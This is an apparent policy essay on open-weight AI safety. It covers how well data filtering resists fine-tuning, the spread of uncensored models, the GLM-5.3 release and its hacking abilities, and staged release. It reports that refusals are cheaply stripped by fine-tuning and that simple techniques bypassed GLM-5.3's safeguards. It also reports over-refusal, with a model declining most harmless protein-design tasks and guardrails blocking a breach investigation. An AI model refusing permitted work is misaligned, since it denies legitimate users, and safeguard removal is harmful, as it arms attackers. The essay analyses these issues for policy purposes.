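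The paper suggests at one point that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, but its experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, not 10,000. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, 54% against 60%, though that gap is uncertain with only three runs of each. The paper's discussion is more careful, treating the result as a limit on what filtering can guarantee, not on how useful it is. An attacker still has to find the missing material, but a developer can no longer cite the number of steps in one test as proof that a model is hard to retrain.

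Filtering remains the best available safeguard for open weights. In the *Singapore Consensus*, a July 2026 statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They add that society must also prepare for misuse, since prevention alone won't be reliable once weights are public.

### What a durable safeguard costs

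When anyone can remove a model's refusals for $200, the alignment tax falls mainly on people who don't bother to remove them. A safeguard that lasts extends that tax to everyone who needs the missing ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accepts that filtering can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times better than later defences, but warns that filtering may also reduce useful abilities.

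*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) measures both, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also made the model worse at medicine by reversing ordinary training on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to increase the model's errors instead of reducing them. They compared this method with filtering alone, filtering individual words, and filtering followed by unlearning after pretraining.

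The table shows their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in error compared with an unfiltered model, and the last shows how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
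| Filtering words | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, relearning took 20 times as much training as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model. However, the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Suppression damaged knowledge of biology less than unlearning did. But every method damaged biology much more than general knowledge, even though biology was not the target.

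Filtering is a poor fit where the same knowledge has good and bad uses, because it withholds that knowledge from everyone, while a refusal can depend on the request. A model that knows no virology can't help someone develop a vaccine, and people who defend computer systems need to understand how attacks work. Lermen and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, and Casper and colleagues still list it as an open question for hacking. Developers can filter most strictly when few legitimate users need the material.

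More precise filters should reduce the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. It also reports that most leading companies already do some basic filtering. But a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter was too broad or too narrow, and correcting the mistake can mean retraining the model from the beginning.

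Another approach is to make two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so that the developer can remove that part from one copy and keep it in another. The developer could publish the first copy and offer the second to approved researchers. A virologist would then have to apply for access to a hosted model and lose the independence that open weights are meant to provide.

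## Does open release let everyone avoid safety costs, and what should follow?

Anyone who wants an open model without refusals can usually download one that somebody else has already modified. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted those on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, more than a thousand people and groups published 3,471 original uncensored models there. The site also held 8,164 copies compressed to run on less powerful computers. In late 2025, somebody released a program that automates the work, and new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

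Many users don't have to choose a model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Hartford's Dolphin family powered 30% of them, mainly because a popular catalogue of ready-to-run models includes it. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. That growth began before the surge in new models, so ease of installation probably matters more than the number of uncensored models.

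Hartford had expected service providers to add their own restrictions to an unrestricted model, but at least one company commissioned a Dolphin model and sells access to it as an uncensored product.

### Why copies outlast takedowns

If Hugging Face deletes an original model, the copies stay up on other accounts and other sites. One producer's 192 originals had led to roughly 1,800 copies by other people. Taking down the copies might work better, since three accounts made 52% of them. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that the account's models survive in further copies. Websites also can't delete files that people have already downloaded.

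### What the counts leave out

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. It apparently had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the 25% is a rough figure.

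The counts also don't measure how many people use these models. A repository, the page from which people download a model, counts once whether it has ten downloads or a million. Without download figures for the uncensored models, we can't work out their share of all open-model downloads. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b alone was getting more than three million downloads a month. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (public bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, which suggests that most have a small following. But the study left out private copies and Chinese hosting sites.

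The counts also don't measure harm. Some of these models are less compliant than their label implies. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A model that complies may still give useless help. The most common size for an uncensored model is 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop and much less capable than the leading models.

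### The release of GLM-5.3

The same problem arose with a far more capable model on 14 August 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, presented GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights. The 320-billion-parameter model had skills similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months earlier and gave it only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing.

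Z.ai first held the weights back for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company wanted to test and strengthen its safeguards, and during that time it gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The article also lists Z.ai's protections: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are run-time safeguards, so only the trained refusals would be released with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that after release it could not control how people changed or used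 the model.

The weights for GLM-5.3 came out on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news article, puts the minimum for running them at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware barrier brutal. That requirement excludes most hobbyists, but probably not an organized criminal group, which can rent the machines. A cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, was also available by the end of September.

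On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its own assessment. It rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but not past Claude's. They also acknowledged that defenders could use the same abilities.

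Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models. In jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a software developer noted this financial motive but still thought Anthropic was right. Others have confirmed Anthropic's claim about capability. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading models were still ahead.

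Anthropic's comparison of safeguards matters less, because a downloader could have retrained GLM-5.3 to remove even excellent refusals. The weak refusals mostly saved attackers some work.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered the warnings on 6 October in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and little serious harm was visible. He concluded that if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden leap in danger.

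Later that month came a wave of critical software flaws that some people called Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier post but felt "nervous" about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a long and expensive period of repairs. One of Lambert's remaining arguments is that an attack needs several things to go right. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. (Criminals have a lot of practice at that.)

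Neither the quiet month nor the bad one settles the matter. Victims often discover a break-in late and may never learn which model the attackers used. The Black October flaws, including PHP2Shell, became public through disclosures, which don't show whether an open model helped anyone find or exploit them.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Lermen and colleagues, who removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals for under $200, argued in 2023 that developers should assess the risks of fine-tuning before publishing weights. Developers should judge the model without its refusals, because an attacker will use that version. If it is too dangerous, they can keep the weights private. Anthropic went further with Mythos and restricted access even to the hosted model.

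One developer's caution achieves little if a rival releases an equally capable model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from two different Chinese companies, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If either company had kept its weights private, attackers could still have used the other's model.

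Defenders of testing can reply that a test is useful even when it doesn't stop a release. Z.ai warned software maintainers roughly what was coming and when. Testers also have to compare the stripped model with what attackers already have, because the tenth model with a given skill adds less danger than the first. The first release therefore needs the most care, and a single developer's decision does matter there.

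### Leaving safety to whoever deploys the model

Lambert drew a different lesson from the removal experiments in *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* (Interconnects, 2023), calling safety training in open weights a hollow approach that protects the publisher from liability but doesn't prevent malicious use. Lambert still wanted Meta to train its Llama models to refuse, because Meta uses them in its own products and supplies them to cloud companies. But Lambert argued that Meta should no longer be liable for a model once someone else fine-tunes it. Lambert thought the important decisions happen when somebody else runs the modified model and attracts users to it.

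This works well for public services, whose owners a regulator or court can find, but badly for people who run a model at home. It also undervalues refusals that nobody bothers to remove. A teenager who downloads a standard model and asks it about suicide will get a response shaped by its original safety training, even though an expert could have removed that training in an afternoon.

Lambert could accept both points and still say that refusals in the weights won't stop a capable attacker, as the experiments found. However, the 2023 argument relied on safety being added late in training, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Lambert wrote that building safety into pretraining without making the model less helpful would be "about 10 times more astonishing" than another removal result. O'Brien and colleagues later came fairly close to doing this for hazardous biology, but it is still unclear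 whether the same approach would work for hacking.

### Whether restrictions reach attackers

Some writers think the attempt to keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers has already failed. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit such abilities to well-meaning people.

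Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions mostly hold back defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more processors and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organization without AI, and AI that can write deceptive messages has been available for years without transforming crime. Saxe concludes that companies should offer their strongest hosted models widely while watching for abuse.

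When Hugging Face investigated a breach that involved OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The false refusals were a serious obstacle for the victim of an attack, and open weights provided a way around them.

Part of Saxe's argument counts against open release, though. Saxe says attackers will avoid hosted models because a company can monitor and block them. Saxe also says attackers can remove an open model's safety training and teach it to attack, making it more useful to them than a closed model. If that's right, hosted access helps defenders more than attackers, an advantage open weights lack. Saxe still wants American companies to release more open-weight models, partly because Saxe thinks abandoning that market would be risky.

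Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, appeal to the record of open-source software, which they call safe and secure. The analogy is imperfect because most people want security fixes for their own protection, while a refusal restrains the person who has the model. Even if the analogy fails, a practical objection to a national ban is that it would not apply to developers abroad, and the strongest open models are Chinese.

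Commercial interests also complicate the argument for restriction. An unnamed source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, claims that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, according to Lawfare. Those labs lose business to free alternatives. Their warnings may still be correct, but governments have reason to want tests from bodies that don't sell models, such as CAISI.

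### Releasing in stages

A developer can also widen access gradually. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to security partners two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts that temporary limit with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software.

Staged access lets a developer learn from real use while it can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It also gives defenders a head start. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. It has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

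But the protection ends when the weights become public, and two weeks is very little time to repair software that thousands of organizations run. The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either, judging by Anthropic's tests a month after release. A company could extend the early stages for as long as the danger lasts, but then some users might never get the weights. They would have to trust the company's judgment about who counts as a defender, the dependence that supporters of open models want to escape. For the most dangerous abilities this may be acceptable, particularly if someone other than the developer decides who gets access.

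### How high a tax can closed developers still afford?

The closer open models are to closed ones, the harder it is for a closed developer to accept a performance tax. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. AISI looked only at cybersecurity, and had also measured the gap through most of 2025.

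| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | about 6 months |

These figures come from different tests and models, so they can't be read as a trend. AISI's two figures are the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, because the same body measured both. All the figures in the table leave out models that companies use internally and haven't released.

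For a customer, what matters is how much more useful the closed model is. Let *V*c be the value of the work that the closed model could do without its safeguards, and *V*o the value of the work that the best open model does. If prices are equal, the customer gains by staying with the closed model as long as its performance tax *t* satisfies

*t* < 1 − *V*o / *V*c.

Suppose the closed model could complete 80 jobs out of 100 and the open one 72. The closed developer can then afford a tax of up to 10%. If the open model improves to 76, the limit falls to 5%. (The figures are illustrative, and a customer who has to set up and run the open model will tolerate somewhat more.)

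A filter that adds 1% to computing costs fits easily within either limit. Refusals are different because they affect a few professions heavily. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than three-quarters of the harmless protein-design tasks in the test by Weidener and colleagues, and no plausible lead in general ability would make up for that. A closed developer can therefore lose nearly all its biologists while keeping most of its customers. Faster progress would help the developer somewhat by making a lead of a few months worth more.

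The lead also gives society time to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and the weights of GLM-5.3 were public on 28 August, less than five months later. In that period the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix, and installation is the hard part that remains, according to jyn.dev. A hospital that updates its computers only once a year, in March, would have gained nothing from this lead.
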